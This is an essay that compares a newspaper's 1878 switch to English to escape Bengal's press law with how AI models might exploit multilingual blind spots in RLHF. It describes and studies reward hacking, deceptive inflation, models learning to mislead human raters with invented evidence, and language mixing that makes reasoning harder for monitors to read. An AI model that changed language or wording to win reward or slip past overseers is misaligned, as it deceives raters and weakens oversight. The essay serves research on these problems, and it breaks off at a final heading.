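The *Amrita Bazar Patrika* did quickly become an English paper in 1878, but it had previously been bilingual rather than Bengali only. According to Heidelberg University Library's *Amrita Bazar Patrika*, a catalogue note, it began as a Bengali weekly and had printed news in both English and Bengali since moving to Calcutta in 1871. The Endangered Archives Programme's *Amrita Bazar Patrika*, a list of the surviving issues, gives no language label for the issue of 14 March, the day the Act passed, and labels the next one, a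 week later, "English".

So Ghosh already had writers, type and some readers for English, and that week he dropped the Bengali. Neither catalogue records how much of the paper had been in each language, so it is hard to judge how big a change this was. The staff may have had to fill only half the columns with new English text, or almost the whole newspaper if English had previously taken up only a page or so.

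Ghosh's best-known remark does not explain the switch. Before the Act passed, Sir Ashley Eden, the lieutenant-governor of Bengal, is supposed to have offered him government patronage if he would let officials vet the paper. Ghosh replied that there ought to be "at least one honest journalist in the land". The Better India says that this refusal led to the Act. Eden supported the bill in Council and said he had pressed for such a law, but his predecessor had also called for one, and the extracts came from four regions. The Better India elsewhere quotes Srikanta Ray's 1906 book *Bengal Celebrities* for the belief that the blow "was aimed mainly at the Patrika", but what people were saying a generation later is weak evidence of what Lytton intended.

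### Outside the rule but easy to read

Changing to English put the *Patrika* beyond the Act, which did not cover English. The change hid nothing from officials, because English was the language they read best. Before March 1878, an official who didn't know Bengali needed a translator for part of the paper, but afterwards he could read all of it himself.

(Arbuthnot himself may not have noticed. In October he used the *Patrika* as an example of the Indian-language papers that British society in India never discussed, seven months after it had become an English one.)

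Bengalis who knew no English could no longer follow the *Patrika* unless someone translated it while reading aloud. This probably affected more people than the paper's sales would suggest, because, as Arbuthnot pointed out, most people who knew what was in an Indian-language newspaper had heard it read aloud.

These were also the people the Act was meant to protect. Ghosh kept his press and his freedom to criticise, but the government no longer had to worry about his effect on readers it considered ignorant and excitable. If Lytton wanted to keep hostile journalism away from the masses, the switch achieved much of that. At least one Bengali paper, the *Sadharani*, called the switch a "worthless gesture", according to a paper on the Bengali press from Vivekananda College.

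Indian-language papers could still translate articles from the English ones. Raja Siva Prasad told the Council in 1882 that they did this, and that it put the responsibility on somebody else. The Act gave them no such protection, so an editor who translated a hostile article from the *Patrika* would have taken a risk that Ghosh had escaped.

### The case against the Act, and its repeal

William Gladstone, then in opposition, attacked the Act in the House of Commons on 23 July 1878. He objected that one man could lawfully publish an article in English while another might be ruined for printing it in translation (Hansard, *Motion for an Address*). He asked whether the government trusted readers of English but not people who read only Indian languages. He added that English papers had received a large share of the penalties under Canning, so their record of loyalty was no better.

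In his strongest argument, Gladstone asked why the government should be afraid to prosecute disloyal writers in front of the Indian public if, as the Act's supporters insisted, the great mass of Indians were loyal. Evans had offered a partial answer in March, when he said that newspapers could lawfully reprint whatever was said at a trial, so a prosecution would spread the offending article further. But that objection applies to every public prosecution for sedition, whatever language the article is in.

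The two sides had read the same extracts. Arbuthnot thought they showed that the press was trying to turn the population against British rule. Gladstone found much of the material silly and some of it useful, and saw complaints about particular taxes and officials like those people made in England. His motion, which asked only that Parliament receive reports of any action under the Act, failed with 152 votes in favour.

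The secretary of state for India, Lord Cranbrook, approved of the Act in general but disliked the clause that let publishers submit proofs, and the Council removed it in October. Some petitioners complained that this made the law harsher. They had a point, because publishers who could not afford a deposit had lost their only alternative. The Council again refused to allow appeals to the ordinary courts.

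By then, Arbuthnot said, seditious writing had "entirely stopped", although the government had never needed to use the Act. One province had mistakenly started proceedings over articles that predated the law, but then dropped them. Thornton agreed that the papers' tone had improved. Both men had voted for the law, and Thornton relied on the same kind of official selections as before. Still, the threat of losing a press probably made some editors more careful.

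Lytton's successor, Lord Ripon, presided over the repeal on 19 January 1882. W. W. Hunter, who had examined the Indian press every week for six years, told the Council of the Governor General of India that officials had used the repressive clauses against only one of the roughly 230 newspapers they could have acted against. Hunter thought such powers had no place in permanent law and that the real remedy for ignorant readers was more schools. Evans, who had voted for the Act as an emergency measure, now voted to end it because the emergency was over. Seditious articles again fell under the Penal Code, although the government kept a power to stop seditious publications from abroad.

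Hunter offered the single case as evidence of restraint, and perhaps it was, but a threat can work without being carried out. The *Patrika* changed its language before any magistrate had time to ask it for a bond.

### Whether the Act caused the switch

The timing is very good evidence that the law prompted the switch to English. The Council had prepared the bill in private and passed it in a day, so if Ghosh had planned the change for other reasons, it fell in the same week by chance. The issue numbering also suggests that the publishers changed the language in haste and settled the formalities later. The first four English issues continued the old series, and the paper did not restart at volume 1, number 1 until 18 April.

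The general effect of such a law on newspapers is much harder to judge. The *Bharat Mihir* and the *Murshidabad Patrika* promised to keep writing in Bengali, and the Vivekananda College paper describes Bengali newspapers hurrying to declare their loyalty. The *Amrita Bazar Patrika* was unusual in already publishing partly in English, and people remember it because it switched to English. A penalty on one form of expression can change the form without changing the opinion, but one newspaper cannot show how often this happens. Penalties on an AI model's visible reasoning raise the same worry.

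The *Patrika* stayed in English after the Act was repealed, and became a daily in 1891. The law explains why the paper changed language in March 1878, but something else must have kept it in English after the repeal, most likely the educated readers in other provinces who knew English but not Bengali.

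## Raters and reward models that know some languages better than others

The *Patrika* gained by switching from Bengali to English because Lytton's Council had written a law that covered Bengali but not English. In RLHF, one language can gain an advantage over another without anyone intending it. If raters or a reward model score the same answer higher in Hindi than in English, training favors Hindi for a reason unrelated to the quality of the answers.

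### What developers disclose

In its 2022 paper on InstructGPT, the model that preceded ChatGPT, OpenAI reported that it had hired about 40 contractors as raters, who mostly spoke English. It estimated that about 96 percent of the requests in its data were in English. OpenAI acknowledged that the raters did not represent everyone who would use the model, and also noted that InstructGPT often replied in English to instructions in other languages. Because there was so little data in those languages, it is hard to say whether the raters contributed to this.

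Disclosure was still not routine three years later. Researchers at the AI company Cohere wrote in *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety* (Peppin, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2025) that developers did not routinely list even the languages their models supported. Mistral claimed to support only a handful, though people used its models in many more. A list would not reveal much about oversight anyway. Peppin and colleagues thought it more useful to know how much work a developer had put into each language and how the model performed in it. Outsiders therefore have little information about how many of a company's raters read Burmese, for instance. The researchers also report that models' safeguards tend to be weaker in *low-resource languages*, which have little text available for training.

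A shortage of reviewers who read Burmese has been a problem before. Reuters reported in 2018 that Facebook had only two Burmese speakers reviewing problematic posts in early 2015, when millions of people in Myanmar were already using the site. Facebook left posts up by default until somebody reviewed them, and posts calling for violence against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority, stayed up. The people who wrote them were using their own language to reach readers who shared it, not to hide anything. Automatic translation was a poor substitute for reviewers. Reuters found that Facebook's tool had translated a Burmese call to kill Muslims into a sentence about rainbows.

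### Reward models in 23 languages

Researchers can test a reward model without knowing who its raters were. *M-REWARDBENCH* (Gureja, Miranda and colleagues, 2024) started from an English test in which each item contains a request, a good answer and a worse one. A reward model passes an item if it scores the good answer higher, so guessing gets half of them right. The researchers translated the items with Google Translate, had people check the results, and removed items that had translated badly or made sense only in English, which left about 2,870 items in each of 23 languages.

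All the reward models tested did worse on average in the other languages than in English. General chat models used as judges lost about 3 percent. Models built specifically to produce a score lost more than 8 percent on average, and the worst of these lost more than 13 percent. Across all the models, accuracy was highest in Portuguese, at 68.7 percent, and lowest in Arabic, at 62.8 percent.

Those averages combine very different models. GPT-4 Turbo, the best of them, did almost equally well in every language, scoring from 81.9 percent in Persian to 85.2 percent in French. Tülu 2, a smaller model, fell from 73.6 percent in German to 57.5 percent in Persian, which is not far above guessing. Some of the gap may come from the quality of the test's translations. Gureja and colleagues found that scores were one to three points higher with Google's translations than with a weaker system's, so perfect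 translations might raise them a little further.

A reward model for Korean does not necessarily need Korean training data. In *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024) collected 86,000 English examples of preferred and rejected answers and machine-translated them into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese. They then trained a separate reward model on each version, starting from two small multilingual language models. In all four languages, the English-trained model was on average more accurate than the one trained in the language of the test, usually by three or four points.

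The reason seems to be that a reward model is built on a language model that has already learned from text in many languages, so the preference data only teaches it which answers people like. Hong and colleagues measured how much each training run changed the model's internal representations of the same text in five languages, and found that training in English changed them least. Training in Korean made the representations of different languages more alike, so the model probably lost some of what it had learned about each.

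English had one advantage in the comparison, because its data was original and the rest was machine-translated. On ordinary chat in Chinese, the English-trained reward models were 11 and 14 points less accurate than the Chinese-trained ones, but large gains on reasoning tasks made up for this. Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese also have a great deal of text online, so the result may not hold for languages that the underlying model has barely learned.

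More recent reward models have nearly closed the gap on this test. In *MR3*, Anugraha, Hung and colleagues (2025) trained models on 100,000 examples in 72 languages to write out their reasoning and then give a score. The table below compares the largest of these models with Qwen3-14B, the general model it was trained from, and with R3, an earlier reward model trained from the same model but only on English.

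| Model | English accuracy (%) | Average over 23 languages (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, with no further training | 89.7 | 88.5 | 1.3 |
| R3, trained on English | 91.0 | 88.1 | 2.9 |
| mR3, trained on 72 languages | 90.8 | 89.2 | 1.6 |

Most of the improvement since 2024 came from better general models, since Qwen3-14B had a gap of only 1.3 points before anyone trained it as a judge. Training on English raised its English score and slightly lowered the average for other languages, while training on 72 languages raised both. This fits with the earlier finding about English data, because Hong and colleagues compared English with one other language at a time and never with a mixture. (R3 and mR3 also differ in the amount of training data, so language may not explain the whole difference between them.)

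The small gap of 1.6 points does not show that the problem is solved, because the 23 languages do not include Burmese, Swahili or Amharic. Sha and Zhu (2026), in *Verifying the Subjective*, worked with 50 low-resource languages and found settings in which conventional reward models deteriorated significantly. They replaced the single overall score with a checklist of specific criteria, each of which the reward model has to justify. They report substantial improvements, particularly where the conventional reward models had done badly.

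### What an unread answer is worth

Training uses the score an answer gets, and accuracy on pairs of answers does not show what score an unreadable answer gets. As a made-up example, suppose raters give sound answers 8 out of 10, faulty answers 2, and answers they cannot read 5. They can read every answer in English but only 40 percent of the answers in another language.

If 40% of raters can read a language and the other 60% give every answer in it a 5, a faulty answer that gets a 2 from those who can read it averages 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 5 = 3.8. A sound answer that gets an 8 from them averages 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 5 = 6.2.

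| Share of answers read | Score for unread answers | Faulty answer | Sound answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | none needed | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| 40% | 5 | 3.8 | 6.2 | 2.4 |
| 40% | 2 | 2 | 4.4 | 2.4 |
| 80% | 5 | 2.6 | 7.4 | 4.8 |

A faulty answer scores 1.8 points higher in the other language than in English, and a sound answer scores 1.8 points lower. With a default score of 5, switching from English therefore raises a model's average score if it is wrong more than half the time and lowers it if it is right more than half the time. This threshold is the same however many answers the raters can read, because each answer in the other language gets either an accurate score or a 5, and accurate scores average 5 when half the answers are sound. The model is most often wrong on the hardest requests, so the incentive to switch is strongest there.

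Lowering the default to 2 removes the advantage for faulty answers, but sound answers then average only 4.4. A model trained on those scores would earn higher scores by answering everyone in English, including people who asked in the other language. Matsushita wrote his letter in English for a similar reason when the Japanese censor was away.

The difference in reward between sound and faulty answers is 2.4 with either default, because it depends only on the share of answers that raters can read. The default determines whether faulty answers get too much reward or sound ones get too little, but the difference grows only if raters can read more of the answers. This affects speakers of the language even if no model ever switches languages. When they ask a question and the model answers in their language, the extra reward for a sound answer over a faulty one is less than half what it would be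 in English.

Raters do not need to know Burmese to see that a reply to an English question is in the wrong language and mark it down. Similarly, a customs officer who knew no Italian could still have found the Italian poems in a Loeb Martial. So switching languages should raise a model's reward only where more than one language is acceptable, or where nobody is scoring the choice of language, as may happen with its reasoning.

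Automatic judges have been less dependable than people at noticing this. *MM-Eval* (Son, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) gave them pairs of answers, one of which had words from other languages inserted into it. The best judge preferred the clean answer 98 percent of the time, but GPT-3.5 Turbo did so only 54 percent of the time, barely better than chance. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones would probably do much better.

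### How real scores change with language

Son and colleagues also tested something close to the invented example, in 122 languages. They took reading-comprehension exercises that people had translated into all of them, and treated each as a good answer to a prompt asking for such an exercise. To make a bad answer, they combined the passage, question and choices from different exercises into one that made no sense. A judge that could read every language equally well would find the same large difference in quality in all of them.

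In practice, as languages became rarer online, good exercises scored lower and nonsensical ones scored higher, as in the second row of the table. Son and colleagues summarised this by taking the difference between good and bad scores in each language, dividing it by the largest difference in any language, and averaging the results. A perfectly consistent judge would score 1. The commercial models they tested scored about 0.8 or higher, while the open ones rarely exceeded 0.6. The language in the invented example would contribute 2.4 ÷ 6, or 0.4, to the average.

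However, the judges' middling averages came from extreme scores rather than cautious ones. One judge, Prometheus 2, gave an exercise 5 out of 5 in English and called its question clear and focused. It gave the same exercise 1 in Malayalam, describing the question as "disconnected from the passage". It gave a nonsensical exercise 1 in English and 5 in Amharic, where it praised the way the passage supported the question. The judge was inventing faults and merits in texts it could not follow, and its average came out in the middle because the inventions went both ways. This is worse in one respect than the invented example of a rater who gives 5 to everything unreadable. A developer who noticed a long run of 5s might guess what was happening, but a 1 or a 5 with a confident explanation looks like a real judgement.

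A more recent study, *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026), found a different pattern. It gave eight automatic judges the items from M-RewardBench and compared the scores themselves instead of checking which answer won. The same content generally scored higher in languages with less text online. Hindi, Hebrew and Arabic were near the top for almost every judge, and English, French, Italian and Spanish were near the bottom. For chat models scoring from 1 to 5, the most and least favoured languages differed by about half a point.

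A test that only compares pairs of answers in the same language cannot detect whether a judge scores some languages higher than others. If a judge adds half a point to every answer in Hindi, the better of two Hindi answers still scores higher. Some judges chose the better answer more than 90 percent of the time in languages that they scored very differently. When Zhou and colleagues applied a single pass mark to every language, the share of answers that passed differed between languages by as much as 43 percentage points.

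Zhou and colleagues suspected that uncertainty made the judges give higher scores in languages they knew less well. They measured uncertainty by how improbable each answer was according to the underlying model. Languages with more improbable text did get higher scores. But the language still predicted the score after they controlled for this, and within a single language the more improbable chat answers tended to score lower. So uncertainty is probably part of the explanation, but something about the languages themselves also affects the scores.

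Translation could account for some of the difference, since most of the text in M-RewardBench came from Google Translate. But it probably doesn't explain the direction of the effect, because clumsy translation should make an answer look worse, and the translated answers scored higher than the English originals.

Good answers lost points in one study and gained them in the other, possibly because the studies used different languages. Hindi and Hebrew are low-resource only by comparison with English or French, whereas the 122 languages included some that the judges could hardly read. Perhaps a judge becomes lenient when a language is somewhat unfamiliar and starts guessing when it is very unfamiliar, though nobody has tested this directly. Both patterns favour faulty answers in the less familiar language, which is what matters for concealment.

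A constant bonus is also easier to correct than guessing. Zhou and colleagues reduced the differences in pass rates by an average of 61 percent by adjusting the scores separately for each language. This would not have helped Prometheus 2 in Amharic, because changing every score by the same amount does not separate exercises from nonsense.

The study's newest judges, GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen3-32B, both showed the same bias, but much stronger models existed by the time it was published. The strongest current judges may be less biased.

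### Raters who see only part of what happened

Rating an answer in an unfamiliar language is one case of a more general problem, in which people rate work they can only partly see. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses the general problem mathematically. In its simplest example, an AI assistant installs software and the rater sees only a log of messages. The assistant can run commands in a way that hides errors. If the log doesn't mention one of the programs, the rater has to guess whether the assistant skipped it or tried to install it, failed and hid the failure.

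In their theory, each course of action has two values. The true value is what it would be worth to a rater who saw everything. The apparent value is what a rater who sees only the log expects it to be worth. Raters compare pairs of logs and usually prefer the one with the higher apparent value, and do so more reliably when the difference is large. With unlimited comparisons, RLHF learns the apparent values and trains the model to maximise them.

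The rater can be wrong in two directions, so the theory measures average overestimation and average underestimation separately. Suppose that the behaviour RLHF selects is not truly the best, and that the truly best behaviour does not look best to the rater. Lang and colleagues proved that the selected behaviour must then do at least one of two things, compared with the best one:

- *Deceptive inflation*: the rater overestimates it more, and it looks better as a result.
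- *Overjustification*: the rater underestimates it less, but it is truly worse, because the model has given up something of value to make a good impression.

For any behaviour, apparent value minus true value equals average overestimation minus average underestimation. The selected behaviour has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the best behaviour, so this difference must be larger for it. It must therefore produce more overestimation or less underestimation than the best behaviour. "Deceptive" here means that the behaviour systematically creates false beliefs because doing so is rewarded, whether or not the model intends to deceive.

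The rater's level of trust determines which of the two occurs. In the example with hidden errors, a rater who rarely suspects a cover-up teaches the assistant to hide errors. In another example, a successful installation normally produces no message. If the rater suspects that silence means the assistant did nothing, the assistant learns to produce long logs, even though the rater dislikes reading them. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends the weekly meeting detailing last week's work and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

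Both outcomes appear in the invented scores. Raters who give 5 to unread answers are too trusting of the faulty ones, so switching language is deceptive inflation. Raters who give them 2 are too suspicious of the sound ones. A model that answers a Burmese speaker in English to get full credit is overjustifying, because it gives up the language the person wanted. The theorem applies most directly to a language that no rater can read, because it assumes that the model's behavior completely determines what the rater sees. That assumption fails if an answer sometimes happens to reach a rater who knows the language.

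Developers might try to correct for a blind spot once they know about it. The paper considers the best case, in which they know exactly what the rater would believe after seeing each log. Sometimes this is enough to work out what the rater really wants, as in the example with long logs, where the corrected training teaches the assistant to install the program quietly. It is not enough in the example with hidden errors, because a successful installation looks the same to the rater whether or not the assistant was set to hide errors. Developers can then learn only an average of the two outcomes' values, however many ratings they collect. In four small simulations, correcting for the rater's beliefs produced the best behaviour three times, though Lang and colleagues attributed one of those three to luck.

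If a rater cannot understand either of two answers, more comparisons by that rater will not establish which is better, so someone who can read the answers has to compare them.

### An experiment with human raters

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary RLHF makes a model's mistakes harder for people to catch. They used two small language models, each with about seven billion parameters. One answered questions about long passages by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice, and the other wrote programs.

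The researchers trained one version of the question-answering model with a reward model based on people's judgements of similar arguments, and another with a reward model based on general preferences from a public chatbot website. They had no large set of human judgements for programming. In a trial, people mostly checked programs with a few simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem.

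The researchers then paid people to judge the models' work before and after training, on 250 questions for each task. Thirty-five native English speakers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to judge each answer about a passage. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it. The judges did not know which version of the model had produced the work, and they were paid more for correct judgements.

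| Task and reward | Judgements that were wrong, before and after (%) | Wrong answers that people accepted, before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward specific to the task | 42.9 → 58.5 | 41.0 → 65.1 |
| Questions, general reward | 40.8 → 48.2 | 46.7 → 70.2 |
| Programming | 31.3 → 45.7 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

After training, people approved of the models' work 6 to 14 percentage points more often, although it was hardly more likely to be correct. In the first row, their judgments after training were wrong more than half the time. They used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the programs after training, so they had not become careless.

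The trained question-answering model argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence, including statistics. The trained programming model wrote incorrect programs that passed the raters' own tests. Its programs also had fewer separate, named parts and more tangled logic, so people who could not follow a program had to rely on testing it.

The raters knew the language but could not have read everything. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (the short pieces into which a language model divides text), or around 4,000 words. At an ordinary reading speed, a person can read roughly a fifth of that in three minutes. Fluent raters who are short of time also have to judge text they mostly haven't read.

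In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the experiment's code and found serious problems with the training. The reward models for the question-answering task never received the passage, so they scored each answer and its argument without being able to check either. The language model received only the beginning of the passage, which in about 87 percent of cases did not contain enough information to answer the question. The model had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward model could not have rewarded it for doing so, so it could learn little except how to sound convincing.

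Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with a newer language model and gave the full passage to both that model and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent, whereas Wen and colleagues had seen no real improvement in the original experiment. The reward model's score now rose along with true accuracy. When the passage was cut off again, accuracy was close to chance, so access to the full passage accounted for most of the gain. Even then, accuracy did not fall during training as it had in the original experiment, which suggests that the original result also depended on the older model or how it was prompted.

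They repeated only the version with general preferences, not the study with human raters. For programming, they found that the training setup cut off about a third of the problems and limited how long the programs could be. This may have encouraged the dense code that people found hard to read, but they did not retrain that model. Wen and colleagues told them they had deliberately limited the information because human judges in earlier work had not seen the whole story either. Those judges had other help, though, and the original paper does not mention the restriction.

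The re-examination does not change the finding that raters accepted more of the wrong answers, but it undermines the claim that a normal RLHF setup caused this. A competent developer would not deliberately train a model to answer questions about a story using a reward model that was never given the story.

For the same reason, the experiment is better evidence about unread text than about RLHF in general. The reward model was like an overseer who cannot read the language, and training against it made answers more persuasive but no more accurate. A developer could accidentally create this situation in a language that the reward model barely knows. The comparison is imperfect because a language model that knows Burmese well could still learn to answer correctly in it, whereas the language model in the experiment could not have learned what happened in the part of the story it never received.

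Neither Lang and colleagues nor Wen and colleagues tested whether a model would change language to get a better score. Lang and colleagues' mathematical examples are about software logs, and the people in Wen and colleagues' experiment judged English passages and Python programs. Zhou and colleagues warn that models in RLHF might learn to get higher rewards by switching languages, but they did not train a model to test this. A test would need a reward model with a known preference for some language, and requests that a model could reasonably answer in more than one language.

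## Training that makes a model's reasoning harder to read

At least one model began mixing languages during training, although its reward did not depend on language. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, which it had trained only to give correct answers in a set format. R1-Zero became very good at mathematics, and its reasoning sometimes switched between English and Chinese within a single answer.

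### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, started with a base model trained mostly on Chinese and English text. Developers usually train such a model on worked solutions before reinforcement learning. Guo and colleagues skipped this step because they suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit what the model could discover. They told the model only to put its reasoning between one pair of markers and its answer between another.

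The model made 16 attempts at each problem. A program rewarded each attempt for a correct answer and for using the markers, regardless of the content of the reasoning. To score each attempt, training subtracted the average of the 16 rewards from its reward and divided the result by their standard deviation. It then made the wording of above-average attempts more likely. That single score applied to the whole attempt, so if an above-average attempt contained some Chinese, the Chinese became more likely too, whether or not it had helped.

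Average accuracy on problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Guo and colleagues thought the mixing of Chinese and English might come from the text the base model had learned from. That would explain why it mixed those two languages, but not why mixing increases during training, as it did in a smaller model they tested.

### The language-consistency reward

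For R1, the successor to R1-Zero, Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek first trained the base model on thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning. They then repeated the reinforcement learning with a *language-consistency reward*, the fraction of words in the chain of thought that are in the target language, which they added to the rest of the reward.

The comparison between attempts can magnify a loss of 0.05 in reward. Suppose all 16 attempts at a problem are correct, 15 are entirely in English, and one is 95 percent English. The rewards then differ only because of language, and the mixed attempt ends up almost four standard deviations below the average, as far below as a single wrong answer among 15 correct ones would. The mixed attempt falls just as far if all 16 are wrong, because language is again the only difference. If half the attempts are wrong, however, and a correct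 answer earns 1, the same mixture lowers an attempt's standing by only about a tenth of a standard deviation. The language reward therefore has the most effect on problems the model always or never solves, and very little on those it solves about half the time.

Guo and colleagues tested how the language reward affected the smaller model, which has about seven billion parameters. Without the reward, the model increasingly mixed languages in its reasoning as training went on. With it, the language stayed stable, mathematics scores were about the same, and programming scores were slightly lower. They accepted this slight loss because people prefer reasoning they can read.

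Comparing the full-sized R1 with R1-Zero doesn't show how much the language reward lowered performance, because DeepSeek changed much more than that reward between the two models. R1 scored slightly higher than R1-Zero on the American competition (79.8 percent against 77.9) and clearly lower on a Chinese one (78.8 against 88.1).

The reward also counts words without checking what they mean. A chain of thought made of English nonsense would score a perfect 1.

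### Which stage of training brings on mixing

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, compared related models whose training had stopped at different stages. They gave each model the 500 mathematics problems in MATH500, in Chinese and in English, and counted switches between the two languages, ignoring formulas because they look the same in both.

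| Model | Latest kind of training | Chinese problems with a switch (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Predicting text | 14.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Human examples and RLHF | 8.8 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Outcome-based | 77.4 |
| QwQ-32B | Outcome-based | 29.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Human examples and RLHF | 8.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Outcome-based | 10.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Outcome-based, with language reward | 27.1 |

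Language mixing was lowest after RLHF, probably because people write and prefer answers in one language. It was higher after outcome-based training. Li and colleagues also tracked another model during training. Mixing increased step by step, and attempts that mixed languages got better results than single-language attempts at the same problems, so the training favoured them.

In the table, R1-Zero, the model that made language mixing famous, mixed less than R1, even though R1 was trained with a reward for not mixing. Li and colleagues suggest this may be because they always took each model's most likely next word, whereas developers normally allow some randomness. They also call their conclusion about outcome-based training preliminary, because the models differ in more than one stage of training.

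The mixing was also uneven and fairly slight. QwQ-32B-Preview switched languages in 77.4 percent of the Chinese problems but only 0.6 percent of the English ones, and even in the Chinese problems only about 4 percent of its text was in the other language. Most switches covered a word or a short phrase. For example, the model would write "undefined" in the middle of a Chinese sentence. The Chinese equivalents are more ambiguous and take two tokens instead of one. It also used English for technical terms such as "Pythagorean identity" and stock phrases such as "wait a minute". Sometimes it switched entirely to English after getting stuck, but it often still failed to solve the problem.

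### Whether mixing helps

Li and colleagues tested whether the English helped the model by blocking it. When QwQ-32B-Preview was answering a Chinese problem, their program removed English words from the choices for the next word. Accuracy on MATH500 fell by 5.6 percentage points, or about 28 problems in 500, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

On fill-in-the-blank questions from the Chinese university entrance examination, the same restriction raised accuracy. Li and colleagues think the model reasoned better in Chinese on these questions, which probably appeared mostly in Chinese in its training data, but still switched to English by default. They acknowledge that blocking words may itself do some damage. A model that was about to write "Cauchy" has to continue with something less probable, so the interruption may account for part of the 5.6-point drop.

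They then trained a small program to predict whether each possible switch would help, and let it block or force switches. Over five trials, accuracy rose by an average of 1.6 points on MATH500 and 2.9 on the examination questions. The second gain is rather uncertain because it varied by about two points between trials.

Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, gave models logic puzzles in six languages and restricted the script they could reason in, rather than the language. For puzzles in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese, restricting the reasoning to Latin or Chinese script greatly raised accuracy. For Hindi puzzles, Latin script raised it by 44 to 115 percent, depending on the model. For puzzles in English, French and Chinese, the models did best when they reasoned in the puzzle's own script.

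However, allowing both Latin and Chinese script was no better than allowing only one. This suggests that a model benefits from reasoning in a language it knows well, not from alternating between languages. An earlier study by Xie and others, cited by Wang and colleagues, found that answers to logic puzzles were more accurate when they didn't mix languages. Li and colleagues' results also fit this explanation if English is better for some steps of a mathematics problem and Chinese for others.

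Wang and colleagues also found that models mixed languages more on harder problems, and most when the question was in neither English nor Chinese. R1 still mixed languages despite the language reward. The final answers mostly stayed in the language of the question. A person who asks in Hindi may therefore get an answer they can read, with reasoning partly in English that an English-speaking monitor can follow but they may not.

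### A reward for correctness alone

Outcome-based training can make reasoning harder to read in two ways. If no part of the reward depends on wording, training doesn't correct strange habits that do no harm, so the wording can drift. Strange wording can also spread because it leads to more correct answers, in which case removing it would make the model worse. Developers can't tell from a strange phrase alone which of these happened. They have to remove it and check whether accuracy falls, as Li and colleagues did.

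Researchers had noticed the conflict between correctness and readability before R1. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried to reverse a loss of legibility by training a model to write for a weaker reader. Over repeated rounds, they trained a small verifier to predict whether a solution was correct, a "helpful" prover to write correct solutions that the verifier would accept, and a "sneaky" prover to write incorrect solutions that it would accept. As training went on, people with limited time became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions, so writing for the small verifier also helped human readers. However, they became worse at judging the sneaky prover's.

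More recent work shows that a model's reasoning can also have little effect on its answer, or be too incomplete to verify. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained a small model separately on 40 kinds of puzzle. They tested whether the model used its chain of thought by cutting it short at different points and checking whether the answer changed. To test whether the reasoning was complete, they gave it to another model with and without the original question and checked whether that model reached the same answer both times.

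After training, the model relied less on its reasoning in 19 of the 40 tasks, and its reasoning became less complete in 17. In many cases its answer was effectively fixed before it wrote any reasoning. For tasks where the reasoning scored low on both measures, training the model to answer directly worked about as well. A monitor would learn almost nothing from such reasoning about how the model reached its answer, even if every sentence was understandable. Yu and colleagues fixed this without losing accuracy by adding rewards for both measures. Training on a few good examples of reasoning beforehand also helped.

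Outcome-based training can also make a model easier to monitor, as Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) often found with two small models in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*. In their main test, they planted a hint in a question and asked a monitor to judge from the chain of thought whether the hint had influenced the answer. They calculated a score by multiplying the share of influenced answers the monitor caught by the share of uninfluenced answers it correctly cleared. A monitor that catches 80 percent and clears 75 percent scores 0.6, while one that flips a coin scores 0.25.

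Most of the improvement came early. Training on mathematics raised the score by up to 0.11 in the first 300 steps, but the score never returned to that peak with later training. Training on following detailed instructions gave the largest early gain, 0.17, and training on a mixture of subjects kept raising the score for longest. Training on science made one of the models harder to monitor on several tests. Xiong and colleagues measured each early gain at its highest point, which probably makes the gains look somewhat larger and steadier than they were.

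These two studies may not conflict. Xiong and colleagues started with models that had already learned from examples to write long reasoning, while Yu and colleagues mostly started with models that had not, and found that a few examples helped. Xiong and colleagues also found that the gains came with more predictable responses and closer attention to the question, not with heavier reliance on the reasoning. A model can therefore become easier to monitor in their test without its answers depending more on its written reasoning.

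Existing reward models do not seem to favor readable reasoning, even though they learn from human preferences and people prefer text they can follow. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, collected 84,396 chains of thought from 12 open models and measured how much each one helped a weaker model solve the same problem. They then scored a subset with three reward models, using only problems that all 12 models had answered correctly, so that correctness could not affect the comparison. The scores were almost unrelated to how much the reasoning helped, with correlations between −0.09 and 0.02. Reasoning that helps a small model is not necessarily clear to a person, but if reward models do not favor reasoning that helps a small model, they may well not favor reasoning that a person finds clear.

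### Graders that can see the reasoning

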